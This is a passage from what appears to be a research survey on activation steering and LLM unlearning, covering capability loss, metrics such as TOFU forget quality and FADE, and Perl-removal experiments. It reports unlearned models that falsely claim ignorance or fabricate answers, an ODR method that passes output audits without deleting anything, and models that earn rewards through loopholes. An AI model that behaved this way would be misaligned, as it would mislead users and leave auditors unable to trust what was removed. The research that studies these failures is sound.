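|---|---|---|---|
| Honest instructions, no steering | 93 | 95 | 82.2% |
| Dishonest instructions, same vector everywhere | 75 | 89 | about 69% |
| Dishonest instructions, StTP | 77 | 87 | 65.8% |
| Dishonest instructions, StMP | 62 | 89 | 78.9% |

(The MMLU figures measure the effect of each kind of steering on the exam, with 82.2% as the unsteered score.)

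StTP made the model the most honest but lowered its MMLU score by about 16 points, while coherence fell by only 8. Ordinary steering and StMP had the same coherence score, yet their MMLU scores differed by about 10 points. Herbster and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximise honesty while keeping at least 90% of the original coherence, a score of at least 85.5. All three methods met this seemingly strict limit, so it did not rule out a large loss of knowledge.

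Herbster and colleagues attribute the loss to where the boundary between honest and dishonest activations lies. On Llama, the activations for ordinary exam questions were near this boundary or on the dishonest side, so StTP pushed them all the way to the target even though they needed no correction. StTP didn't have this problem on a second model, Qwen3.6-27B.

They also found several small losses. StMP stayed within about 3 points of the original MMLU score when steering towards honesty and lost 0.1 points when steering towards compassion. StTP lost about 4 points for compassion. These results show that steering can preserve most of what MMLU measures. However, StMP scored 62 for honesty, compared with 75 and 77 for the other methods, so some of its advantage on MMLU may come from changing the model's behaviour less.

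Hidden capability loss can also distort conclusions about steering's intended effect. Herbster and colleagues had language models play Among Us, a game in which impostors lie to the rest of the crew. When they steered the impostors towards honesty, the crew's win rate rose from 49% to 95% with StTP and to 80% with StMP. They attribute the increase to honesty because, they say, neither method caused measurable capability loss. But their own results show a 16-point drop on MMLU, a general exam, with StTP. That loss may also make an impostor worse at planning and keeping its lies consistent, so the 80% win rate with StMP is the safer estimate of the effect of honesty alone.

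### What could explain the different results

Answer length is probably part of the explanation. Izawa and colleagues measured coherence on long replies to open questions, but knowledge on a multiple-choice exam. As in the earlier ten-step calculation, small disturbances can build up over a long reply, but not over a single-letter answer. Sprejer and colleagues had the model reason in writing before it chose, so steering could disrupt its reasoning over hundreds of tokens.

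The same build-up can occur over a conversation. When Herbster and colleagues used ordinary steering towards compassion, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to about 18% by the ninth turn. Testing only the first reply would have missed most of the repetition.

It also matters which tokens the researchers steer. In their persona tests, Izawa and colleagues added the vector only while the model was writing. If they did the same on MMLU, the model read the questions and options without steering, and steering could affect little more than the answer. Herbster and colleagues ran their capability tests with steering on every token, including the question. With ordinary steering at the same strength, honesty, the intended effect, reached 75 when they steered every token but only 38 when they steered the reply alone. The choice of tokens could plausibly make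 a similar difference to the damage to capability.

Steering strength can't fully explain the loss of skill, because Izawa and colleagues raised it until the text became incoherent, and MMLU scores still stayed steady for most personas. But strength clearly matters within a single method. At high strengths, ordinary steering towards compassion pushed Llama-3.3-70B below 25% on MMLU, which is no better than guessing. Different papers also measure strength in different units, so their values can't be compared directly.

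The effect of the trait is harder to assess. Only the hallucination persona noticeably changed MMLU scores, and honesty steering did more damage than compassion steering with all three methods that Herbster and colleagues tested. Hallucination and honesty both concern whether the model states what it knows, so they may share features with factual recall. But with ordinary steering, the honesty setting was also twice as strong as the compassion setting, in units based on the gap between good and bad examples for each trait, which could explain some of the extra damage.

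In the Auto Steer results, too, the loss doesn't depend simply on how far the steered trait is from the tested subject. On the 8B model, accuracy was lowest, at 24.7%, after steering towards "educational and accessible" answers, which sounds close to what an exam needs. Humour and emotion are further from exam questions, but steering towards them left accuracy higher, at 32.2% and 33.3%. Steering towards concise or diplomatic answers left it at 60.8%.

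How much the behaviour had to change may better predict the harm in that study. The models' normal answers were already professional, analytical and diplomatic, and steering further in these directions did relatively little harm. Emotional and humorous answers were almost absent before steering, so producing them required a much larger change.

Comparing steered models' answers with and without written reasoning, as suggested earlier for ablated models, would also help, especially if researchers did so both with and without steering on the question. A large gap in accuracy between the formats would suggest that the model still has the knowledge but can't use it over a long answer. If accuracy fell equally in every format, damage to the knowledge itself would be more likely.

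### Forecasting side effects before steering

Testing every vector this way takes a lot of work, so it would help to predict what a vector is likely to disturb. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) first measured how common side effects are. They built a steering vector for each of 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, taking initiative and admitting uncertainty. In each of three models, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. Ong and colleagues applied those vectors at five strengths to 96 prompts, and a language-model judge scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

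They used only steering strengths at which the text did not degenerate, so all the side effects they counted occurred in output that an ordinary reader would probably accept.

In 33% to 50% of the pairs, steering one behaviour significantly changed the other. A typical vector had 22 to 33 side effects. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, whereas random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. So at these strengths, the side effects came mostly from what the direction represents, rather than from the disturbance itself.

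One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. Vectors that made a model take more initiative also tended to make its explanations deeper and its answers less concise, and the opposite vectors did the reverse. Response length alone accounted for at most 19% of the measured couplings, so longer answers getting higher scores can't fully explain the pattern.

The cosine similarity of two steering vectors, which measures how closely they point in the same direction, predicted side effects poorly. The best version explained at most 23% of the variation. One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, but side effects often aren't. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18–26% had opposite effects like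 these.

Low similarity to the refusal direction didn't show that a vector would leave refusals unchanged, either. This matters because developers have used that check to decide whether a vector is safe.

Ong and colleagues therefore forecast a steering vector's effects by estimating how it changes as it passes through the model. Using only unsteered text, they learn a map from activation differences at the layer where they would add the vector to the corresponding differences four or five layers later. They also train a probe, a simple classifier that detects a behaviour from the activations, for each of the 67 behaviours. To make a forecast, they pass the vector through the map and check which way it would shift each probe's output.

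The method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become stronger or weaker for 68–78% of the side effects it flagged as important, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is accurate enough to help a developer decide what to test first, but the predictions were wrong for the other 22–32%. The size of an effect depended mainly on the behaviour it affected, because some behaviours change easily whichever vector a researcher adds.

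The forecasts also cover only what a judge can see in the text. A developer might learn from them that a model will explain less or admit less uncertainty, but can't learn whether it will get more algebra wrong, because none of the 67 scores comes from a test with an answer key.

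## What an unlearned model says about the removed topic

When a user asks about the removed topic, an unlearned model may write gibberish, refuse, give a vague reply or confidently make something up. The training objective largely determines which response it gives.

### One question, five models

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, asked several versions of Llama-3.1-8B what the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, a fictitious author in TOFU, did for a living. The correct answer is civil engineer. The first four models in the table learned this answer and then went through unlearning, while the retain-only model was never trained on it.

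| Model | What training asked for | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | A lower probability for the old answer, without limit | "narratives narratives narratives" |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | The same, plus ordinary training on the retain set | "and and and", or "narratives" again |
| NPO | A lower probability for the old answer, with fading force | Rambling that begins "Being an electrician is a profession that values discipline" |
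| DPO | A preference for "I don't know" replies over the old answer | "My understanding doesn't cover that subject", or "civil engineer" |
| Retain-only | Nothing about this author | "a professional videographer", "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" |

In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) call gradient ascent and NPO untargeted because they specify which answer the model should avoid but not what it should write instead. The model writes whatever remains probable after training, which can change with the amount of training. When Yuan and colleagues used NPO to remove only 1% of TOFU from an older Llama model, the model gave a fluent but false name, Fatima Al-Sabah, for an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

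Refusals seldom appear unless a developer trains for them. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that SimNPO, a simplified variant of NPO, produced no refusals on 400 forget-set questions and that its failures were degenerate text. DPO and fine-tuning on "I don't know" replies, which are targeted methods, do produce refusals. But in the example above, the DPO model's most likely answers also included the fact that unlearning was supposed to remove.

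Other methods train the model towards maximum entropy, which means giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability. *BLADE* (2026) uses such a loss, and its models sometimes answer questions about the removed topic with strings that aren't words, while their other answers stay coherent. RMU pushes activations towards a random vector and, like maximum-entropy training, doesn't specify any wording. Researchers have seen RMU models produce both gibberish and fabrication.

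The choice of forget set also affects an unlearned model's answers. *Confess What You Know* (2026) compares how models trained on differently constructed forget sets answer another question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa. Some still gave the true answer, one gave a fabricated one, and one expressed uncertainty.

None of these objectives trains the model to give a vague but relevant reply, such as a remark about the kinds of work common in Taipei, so a developer who wants such replies has to train for them separately.

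Automatic scores often fail to distinguish these outcomes. They reward gibberish, as in the "always" example, and can miss a paraphrase of the forgotten answer. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) therefore adds a language-model judge, which grades how natural the reply is and how far its meaning is from the true answer. These grades catch both problems, but an invented answer such as "a professional videographer" should do well on both, so a model that makes things up can still look like a success.

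### Fluent erasure as a goal

In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) proposed that a good erasure should remove the knowledge completely, leave unrelated abilities alone, and be "seamless". A seamless edit leaves the model able to write fluently when a user asks about the erased topic. They argue that the ideal is a model that was never trained on the concept. Such a model should not break down at the word "virus", so gibberish is a sign that the edit damaged something.

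Their method, ELM, starts from the original model's ability to write as an expert or as a novice. Let $c_-$ be a prompt that calls for expertise in the unwanted topic and $c_+$ a prompt that calls for a novice. The target distribution for a piece of text $X$ is

$$P_{\text{erased}}(X) \propto P(X)\left(\frac{P(X \mid c_+)}{P(X \mid c_-)}\right)^{\eta}$$

All the probabilities on the right come from the original model. The formula raises the probability of text that a novice would be more likely to write than an expert, and $\eta$ sets how strongly. Gandikota and colleagues used an extreme value, $\eta = 500$. If the novice prompt makes a token 1% more likely than the expert prompt does, the formula multiplies that token's weight by $1.01^{500}$, or about 145.

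ELM then trains the model on a weighted sum of three losses:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{erase}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{fluency}}$$

- $L_{\text{erase}}$ pulls the model's predictions on text about the unwanted topic towards the target distribution.
- $L_{\text{retain}}$ keeps its predictions on other text close to the original model's.
- $L_{\text{fluency}}$ covers what the model writes after a prompt about the topic. The original model first generates a continuation under the target distribution, and the edited model then learns to produce that continuation. The loss ignores the prompt itself, so the model doesn't learn to write the unwanted material.

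The measure of fluency on the erased topic is the perplexity of the edited model's answers under a separate model, Llama-3.1-8B. The results for Zephyr-7B show what the third loss contributes.

| Model | Biosecurity questions | MMLU | Perplexity of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | 58.5% | 6.0 |
| RMU | 30.5% | 57.5% | 24.8 |
| ELM without $L_{\text{fluency}}$ | 27.6% | 55.7% | 29.8 |
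| ELM | 29.7% | 56.6% | 10.9 |

Training with the fluency loss cut perplexity by almost two thirds, while accuracy on the hazardous questions rose by only about 2 points. The fluency loss made little difference for two much larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, because their text stayed fluent without it.

ELM's answers are less impressive than its perplexity. When the researchers asked about a protein from the Epstein–Barr virus, the reply drifted to computer viruses and the release date of the video game *Duke Nukem Forever*. When they asked about vaccine development, ELM replied that the subject sounded too dangerous to pursue. These sentences are readable, but a model that had never been trained on the topic wouldn't warn people off it. The warning probably comes from a training step in which Gandikota and colleagues added a sentence like "This is a harmful concept. Let's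 change the topic" before generating the example continuations. This step makes the model's behaviour consistent, but it also draws attention to the erased topic, which seamless erasure was supposed to avoid. They acknowledge that ELM's text sometimes lacks coherence.

### Why a smoother edit is harder to audit

If ELM fully achieved its goal, a user would find it hard to tell from a conversation that anyone had edited the model. That is a problem when the edit has gone wrong. An auditor can use gibberish to locate the developer's intervention, but a smooth change of subject could come from successful erasure, suppressed knowledge or a topic the model never learned. Gandikota and colleagues warn that someone could remove legitimate knowledge without users noticing, and that harmful knowledge their tests miss could create a false sense of security.

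Checking a model's outputs doesn't show whether the information is gone. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a procedure called ODR that changes a model's responses but leaves its internal representations alone. The responses pass the usual output checks, so a developer could appear to have honoured a deletion request without deleting anything. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) likewise calls current audits superficial and argues for measuring the information left inside the model.

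One response is to design the edit so that an auditor can verify it. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) defines auditability as how well a comparison of the original and edited models separates forget-set examples from retain-set examples. None of the eleven existing methods it tested was auditable while also forgetting well, keeping other abilities and hiding which texts had been in the training data. Auditability and privacy conflict because a signal that shows an auditor what the developer removed can also show an attacker. The paper proposes adding a clear signal after unlearning and masking it in the public outputs, so that only someone with internal access can read it. This seems better than making every edit either obvious or invisible to everyone, though it depends on developers giving auditors that access.

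### How TOFU compares a model with one that never knew

Like ELM, *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) treats a model never trained on the material as the ideal, and it compares unlearned models with one trained only on the data to be retained. Its measure of forgetting, called forget quality, is based on how much more probability a model assigns to a true answer than to false ones.

Suppose the question is which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in. The true answer, reworded, is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction." A false version replaces the genre with "Romance". The truth ratio is

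$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a \in A} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

where $q$ is the question, $\tilde a$ is the reworded true answer, $A$ is a set of five false answers, and $|\tilde a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into an average per token, so long answers aren't at a disadvantage. If that average is 0.8 for the true answer and 0.2 for the false ones, the ratio is 0.25, and the model clearly prefers the truth. A ratio near 1 means it has no preference. Maini and colleagues reworded the true answer because the model may have memorised the original wording.

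The truth ratio has no single correct value, since even a retain-only model assigns some false answers higher probability than others. Maini and colleagues therefore compute it for every forget-set question on both the unlearned and retain-only models, and compare the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each value $r$, the test compares the share of each model's ratios that fall below $r$, and the largest gap between these shares is the test statistic $D$. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. A value near 1 is good, and a value below 0.05 means the test detects a difference between the models.

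None of the four methods reached a score of 0.05 when removing just 1% of the authors. With larger forget sets, some models scored well but had become unusable. When asked about one author's future plans, a model wrote of a successful series "behind running running running".

Forget quality also depends on the size of the forget set. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives the approximation $p \approx 2\exp(-nD^2)$, where $n$ is the number of questions. The same gap between models, $D = 0.2$, gives a p-value of about 0.40 for the 40 questions in TOFU's smallest forget set, which would pass easily, but 0.0007 for 200 questions, which would fail badly. A high p-value from a small test is thus weak evidence that two models behave alike. *CLEAR* (2024), which extends TOFU to images, reports that the p-value doesn't change steadily with the difference between models, and prefers a direct measure of distance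 between the two distributions.

A more basic limitation of forget quality is that it is calculated from the probabilities of fixed answers, so the unlearned model never has to write anything. Cho and colleagues found a case where these probabilities were badly misleading. They reported forget quality as the logarithm of the p-value, so 0 is the best score. Gradient ascent on 1% of TOFU improved the score from −20.73 to −5.03. But when asked what Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's parents did, the model still gave the forget set's answer word for word (a florist and a game developer). The score uses reworded answers, and the training had changed their probability much more than that of the original answers. With the original wording in the formula, the score fell to −31.05.

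A score of −5.03 would still fail the 0.05 threshold, so a careful reader wouldn't have declared success. But a reader could wrongly take a large improvement as proof that the model had forgotten much of the material.

### Scoring each model's answers with the other

Cho and colleagues' alternative, FADE, doesn't need a fixed list of answers. Both models answer the same question 100 times, and each model then scores the other's answers:

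$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_r}\left[\log\frac{p_r(x \mid q)}{p_u(x \mid q)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_u}\left[\log\frac{p_u(x \mid q)}{p_r(x \mid q)}\right]$$

Here $p_r$ is the retain-only model and $p_u$ is the unlearned one. The first term is large if the retain-only model gives answers to which the unlearned model assigns low probability, and the second is large in the reverse case. Identical models score 0. Two retain-only models trained with different random seeds differ slightly, and that difference is a realistic target for the unlearned model.

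For example, on the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, the answer "a professional videographer" had a total loss of 1.2 nats under one retain-only model. Its loss was 2.8 and 6.4 under two others trained with different seeds, so it was fairly plausible under those too. The loss was 25.1 under the NPO model, which adds 23.9 nats to the first term for that answer, and 1,856 under the gradient-ascent model. In the other direction, the DPO model's answer, "My understanding doesn't cover that subject", had a loss of 9.9 under the DPO model and 72.0 under the retain-only model.

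None of the five methods tested brought a model nearly as close to a retain-only model as retain-only models are to each other. One method, IHL, lowers the probability of the old words and raises that of likely substitutes. When it was used to remove 10% of TOFU, forget quality was nearly perfect and scores on retained knowledge were good, but the model's typical answer to the question about the father was "the the the". Gradient ascent, with or without retain-set training, moved the model further from the retain-only model as training went on. Cho and colleagues found the same pattern in image generators after unlearning an artist's style. FADE scores rose from between 84 and 108 before unlearning to between 149 and 342 afterwards, even though a classifier often no longer detected the style.

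Unlearning can therefore make a model less like one that never knew the material. This is strong evidence that older scores don't establish equivalence to a retain-only model, but a large FADE score doesn't show that knowledge remains. A model that has completely lost a fact and declines to answer will score badly if the retain-only model would have guessed. FADE also needs a retain-only model, which limits it to small or artificial tests. Cho and colleagues used the same learning rate for all five methods, so choosing settings for each method might have brought some of them closer to the retain-only model.

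### Honesty after unlearning

FADE counts a plausible made-up answer as correct if the retain-only model would have made it up too. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) call such answers dishonest in *Unlearners Can Lie*. They define an honest unlearned model as one that keeps its abilities and honesty on retained topics, has lost its knowledge of the removed topic, and admits this consistently, even when the user rephrases or repeats the question. The definition covers only behaviour, so a model can be dishonest without intending to deceive.

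All nine methods tested on the biosecurity questions of Li and colleagues failed in some way. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks, a model edited with RMU invented a description, and one edited with NPO repeated unusual tokens. Yuan and colleagues' method, IDK+AP, trains a model on "I don't know" replies. The resulting model often claimed ignorance falsely, since it still chose many correct answers on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

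Gu and colleagues also checked whether refusals last. They recorded how often a model declined to answer or expressed uncertainty, then asked a follow-up question. The last column below is the second figure divided by the first.

| Model | Refused at first | Refused both times | Refusals that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | 1.5% | 83% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% | 14% |
| RMU, then "I don't know" training | 63.4% | 26.2% | 41% |
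| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% | 75% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% | 98% |

BLUR, another unlearning method, used alone, refused both initially and after a follow-up on only 6.6% of questions. RMU removed most of the knowledge, but the model hardly ever admitted a gap. Adding "I don't know" training greatly raised the initial refusal rate, but most of those refusals disappeared after one follow-up. Without follow-ups, the two treatments applied after RMU would have looked about equally good.

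Multiple-choice tests can also mislead. When Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option, models edited with gradient ascent or NPO chose it often, but they chose "I like the weather in California" about as often when it took that place. The NPO model was favoring the last position, whatever the text. Once the researchers shuffled the options, it picked "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the weather sentence 17.7%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

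Their remedy, ReVa, replaces the random vector in RMU's training objective with a refusal direction $r$:

$$L_{\text{ReVa}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t - c\,r\rVert^2$$

In this formula, $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$ of a forget-set text with $T$ tokens, and $c$ sets the length of the target vector. Gu and colleagues computed $r$ from 20 prompts that the RMU model had already declined to answer. Training took about 6 minutes, compared with 211 minutes for IDK+AP.

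ReVa makes refusals more stable, but stability is only part of honesty. Given five options, the RMU model with ReVa picked "I don't know" on only 7.2% of the questions, slightly less than with RMU alone. The training also ties refusal to the topic rather than to what the model still knows, so if unlearning missed a fact, ReVa would teach the model to falsely claim ignorance of it. Gu and colleagues didn't test whether further training brings the knowledge back.

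### Similar forget scores, different behaviour

Reinforcement learning lets developers choose the model's answer more directly. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026) used this method in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* to compare four definitions of a good answer. They trained models to forget targets from RWKU, a benchmark for removing knowledge about real people. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B on new questions, as medians over ten targets. A language-model judge not used in training labelled the answers, and one answer could receive several labels.

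| What the reward favoured | Helpful on the broader topic | Leaked the target's facts | Refused or avoided the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding listed words | 60% | 33% | 73% |
| Avoiding listed words without refusing | 95% | 45% | 33% |
| A useful general answer without specific facts | 98% | 2% | 83% |
| Refusing | 7% | 0% | 100% |

RWKU's forget score, which measures how much the answers overlap with the forgotten facts, improved with all four rewards. The median overlap fell by 0.32 with the first reward, 0.22 with the second and 0.26 with the last. The model trained with the first reward had the largest drop of these three but still leaked facts in about a third of its answers, while the refusal-trained model leaked none. The forget score didn't show which model was safer, or that one was helpful and another refused everything.

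The third reward produces vague but relevant replies. The judge also counted steering clear of the target, which was the intended behavior, as avoidance, so this reward's high avoidance rate isn't necessarily a failure.

The same reward can also lead to different behaviour in models of different sizes. When trained to avoid listed words, the smallest model (0.5B parameters) refused or avoided 98% of questions. The 7B model did so on only 18% and leaked facts in half its answers. Some models also earned rewards through loopholes. A few that were meant not to refuse wrote general text about AI policy, which the training program accepted as an answer but the judge classed as avoidance.

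Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that a model already gives occasionally. The larger models nearly always gave specific facts at first, so Balbastre and colleagues began with a short round of ordinary training on broader answers. The good result for the third reward therefore depends partly on that preparation, and they don't present the result as a fair comparison of methods.

### Which answer is best

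Imitating a model never trained on the removed topic has a clear privacy advantage. If a model declines to discuss one person, an outsider can infer that someone asked for that person's removal. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) examines how "I don't know" replies can expose the removed topics. A model that behaves exactly like a retain-only model does not reveal the removal through its replies.

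But the retain-only model in TOFU is a poor target for unlearning. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o check its answers to forget-set questions, and it classed 74% as hallucinations. They point out that people may believe and repeat such answers, and that someone who asked for their data to be removed might then have to reveal the truth to correct a false story. For a real model, nobody can predict what the retain-only version would write. Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) add in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* that forget quality is a poor guide wherever a refusal or even silence would be better than a guess.

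Part of this conflict comes from the benchmark's design. TOFU's fine-tuning data pairs every question with a confident answer, which probably teaches the retain-only model to guess. If a developer had trained an assistant to admit when it doesn't know about a person, its retain-only version would probably do so too, and imitating that version would produce much the same answer as being honest. The retain-only model is therefore more useful for measuring whether training data still influences a model than for deciding how an assistant should talk.

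For most users, a plain admission of ignorance is the best answer, provided it is true. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) makes the same point about models that process images, where a refusal can hide intact knowledge. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists "That hasn't been included in my training data" as a standard reply. An unlearned model was trained on the removed information, so this reply is false even when the unlearning has worked perfectly. "I don't have that information" would then be accurate.

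For hazardous topics, a refusal such as "I can't help with that" is accurate whether or not the model still has the knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model is safe. *BLADE* defends its meaningless strings by arguing that obvious nonsense can't mislead people the way a plausible wrong answer can. It suggests converting the nonsense into a standard "I don't know" before the user sees it, which would still warn users without making them read the nonsense.

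Training for either kind of reply can make a model decline questions it should still answer. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to say it didn't know about 20 real people. With the usual methods, its utility score on questions about other people fell from 0.61 to zero. Adding a loss that lowers the probability of "I don't know" on retained questions brought the score back to 0.53. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of short factual questions, was still 34%, down from 51% before unlearning, while the MMLU score had barely changed.

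## Unlearning: skills that fail while the output still looks right

A wrong program is harder to spot by reading than a wrong answer about the capital of Canada, because a program can look right and still crash or compute the wrong thing. Researchers can run the program, though, so code is a good test of whether an unlearned model still has the skill its output suggests.

### Removing Perl from Qwen3-8B

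Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, ran their Perl experiments on Qwen3-8B and reported them in November 2026. Perl, a scripting language, served as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill, and the model was supposed to keep its ability to write Python and Bash. They gave the edited model 33 Perl problems, had it write four programs for each, and ran all 132 programs against sets of automatic tests. They measured the damage as normalized execution loss:

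$$L_{\text{norm}} = 1 - \frac{\text{pass}}{\text{pass}_0}$$

Here $\text{pass}$ is the share of programs that work after the edit, and $\text{pass}_0$ is the share that worked before it. A value of 0 means the model writes Perl as well as before, and 1 means that none of its programs work.

In their most closely monitored run, they applied RMU to all 36 layers. The original model solved 93.9% of the problems (about 124 of 132 attempts). Its score fell slowly to 45.5% (60 attempts) over 367 training steps, which gives $L_{\text{norm}} = 1 - 0.455/0.939 = 0.52$. Six steps later, it solved only 11.4% (15 attempts), and $L_{\text{norm}}$ rose to 0.88.

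The model itself probably changed abruptly during this collapse. Pass-or-fail scoring can make a gradual decline look sudden, because one wrong token can break a whole program, but that doesn't seem to explain the collapse here. If every program needs 100 correct tokens and errors are independent, the chance of getting each token right would have fallen from 99.94% to 99.2% over the first 367 steps, and to 97.9% over the next six. The second drop is almost twice as large and took about a sixtieth of the time.

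This was a single run. In eight other all-layer runs, Proud and Fram tested the model only every 11 to 15 steps around the point of interest. Normalized loss rose by 0.13 to 0.45 between consecutive tests, which fits a steep drop but doesn't show exactly how steep. A developer who wanted to stop halfway would have had very little room for error.

### Programs that still look like Perl

How the model failed depended on which layers the researchers edited. In pilot runs, the cut-off or empty replies came from editing either all the layers or just layers 6, 18 and 30. Editing only layer 6 made the model worse gradually, and its failed programs were still recognizable as Perl. Someone who read those programs without running them could easily have concluded that the skill was intact.

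The gradual decline also made it easier to stop in time. Proud and Fram made five runs for each choice of layers and searched the saved checkpoints for one where the model had lost about half of its Perl ability (at least 56%, to allow for measurement error) with little other damage. Its pass rates in Python and Bash could each fall by no more than 10 percentage points, and its loss on general text could rise by no more than 0.05 nats. All five single-layer runs had such a checkpoint, but no wider choice of layers produced one in more than two of five runs.

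After fine-tuning on 8 examples, each of the five models regained at least half of the performance it had lost. A model stopped at exactly 56% loss would go from solving about 41% of problems to at least 68%. Eight examples are far too few to teach a programming language from scratch, so much of the skill had probably survived the edit, as factual knowledge did in the same team's other experiments.

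These results don't show that editing fewer layers is always gentler. Editing layers 4, 7 and 11 caused no progressive decline in Perl, although editing layers 6, 18 and 30 had led to a collapse. Both edits covered three layers, so their position clearly mattered. Changing the layers also changed how many weights the training could move and how strong the edit was in practice. Proud and Fram picked layer 6 in hindsight, and all the Perl experiments used one model and a small set of problems.

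They also tried to remove facts about film directors from the same model. With these facts, every choice of layers gave a clean stop in at least two of five runs. Skills may therefore be harder to remove cleanly than facts, though the two experiments also used different training settings and stopping rules.

### Why token likelihood was a misleading signal

Running test programs after every training step is slow. It is faster to measure how much probability the model gives to the tokens of Perl answers known to be correct. Proud and Fram checked how well this measure reflected the model's ability to write working code by comparing methods at the same threshold, a drop of 0.249 nats in average log-probability. At that threshold, a typical token keeps about 78% of its original probability.

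One of the methods, RepNoise, pushes the model's internal representations of the target material towards random noise. When its eight runs crossed the threshold, they had lost 76–93% of their ability to write working Perl, up from 55–64% one step earlier. The four NPO runs had lost only 8–15% at the same threshold. A developer who relied on likelihood would have judged the two sets of models about equally damaged.

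The averaging problem described earlier could produce such a gap. In a program of 100 tokens, an average drop of 0.249 nats per token adds up to 24.9 nats. If the drop is spread evenly, a token with probability 0.95 falls to 0.74 and is still the model's first choice. If the whole drop falls equally on five tokens, each keeps less than 1% of its former probability, and the program will almost certainly break.

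A second likely reason is that many different programs can solve the same problem. NPO targets the particular answers in the forget set, so the model may name its variables differently or use another kind of loop and still write a working program. Noise in the representations is more likely to damage every version.

The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers took the threshold from other runs, measured some methods with different numerical precision, and chose the rule for counting RepNoise losses afterwards. These problems are unlikely to explain the difference between a 15% loss and a 76% loss.

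Su, Shah and Le (2026) give a similar warning about facts in *PreUnlearn*. They applied gradient ascent to Llama-3.1-8B, using small sets of Wikipedia passages as forget sets, then compared perplexity with accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the passages.

| Passages | Perplexity after unlearning, relative to before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 times | 61.4% | 52.1% |
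| Same topic | 3.49 times | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other topics | 2.31 times | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Perplexity ranked the three groups correctly but overstated how much the model had forgotten. It rose almost fivefold on the forget set, yet the model still answered more than half of the questions correctly. Gradient ascent had made the exact wording of the passages much less likely without removing most of the facts that the questions tested. In the compressed models described earlier, perplexity instead understated the damage.

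### Damage to Bash and other abilities

The Perl edits also damaged Bash. In later checkpoints of the RepNoise runs, the Bash pass rate was 20 to 25 percentage points below its original value, more than twice the permitted drop. Proud and Fram tried to stop five new all-layer RMU runs at the right moment during training, but in three of them the drop in Bash exceeded the limit before Perl reached the target.

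Including a skill in the retain set doesn't guarantee its protection. Proud and Fram did five more runs with a retain set that was half Bash and half Python, and Bash exceeded its limit first in all five. This doesn't show that the extra Bash data made things worse, because the two groups of runs took place separately and five runs are too few for the difference between three failures and five to be meaningful. For Python, the researchers report only whether the loss stayed within the 10-point limit, which it did at the clean single-layer stops.

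Other attempts to remove code have had similar problems. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) tested existing methods on copyrighted code, a narrower target than a whole language. The models forgot the code, but they also lost so much general programming ability that the paper calls them practically unusable. *Reveal and Release* (2025) tried to remove coding as a whole and cut the pass rate to zero on MBPP+, a set of Python problems with many test cases. However, a model that wrote nothing would also score zero.

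In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, an early study of broader losses, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested RMU and an older method called LLMU, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. They tried to remove either the hazardous knowledge covered by Li and colleagues' questions or knowledge of biology in general.

Every edited model scored noticeably lower on both the MMLU exam and MT-Bench, the conversation test, except a Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had edited with RMU themselves, so careful tuning may have helped. The damage was often worse with LLMU. After it removed hazardous knowledge from Llama-3-8B, MMLU accuracy fell from 65.1% to 51.2% and the MT-Bench score from 8.07 to 5.17. These losses partly reflect the stopping rule. Doshi and Stickland accepted any model that answered fewer than 20% of the questions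 on the removed topic correctly and scored above 50% on MMLU and above 5 on MT-Bench.

They also measured perplexity on ordinary web text:

| Model | Original | RMU, hazardous knowledge | RMU, biology | LLMU, hazardous knowledge | LLMU, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
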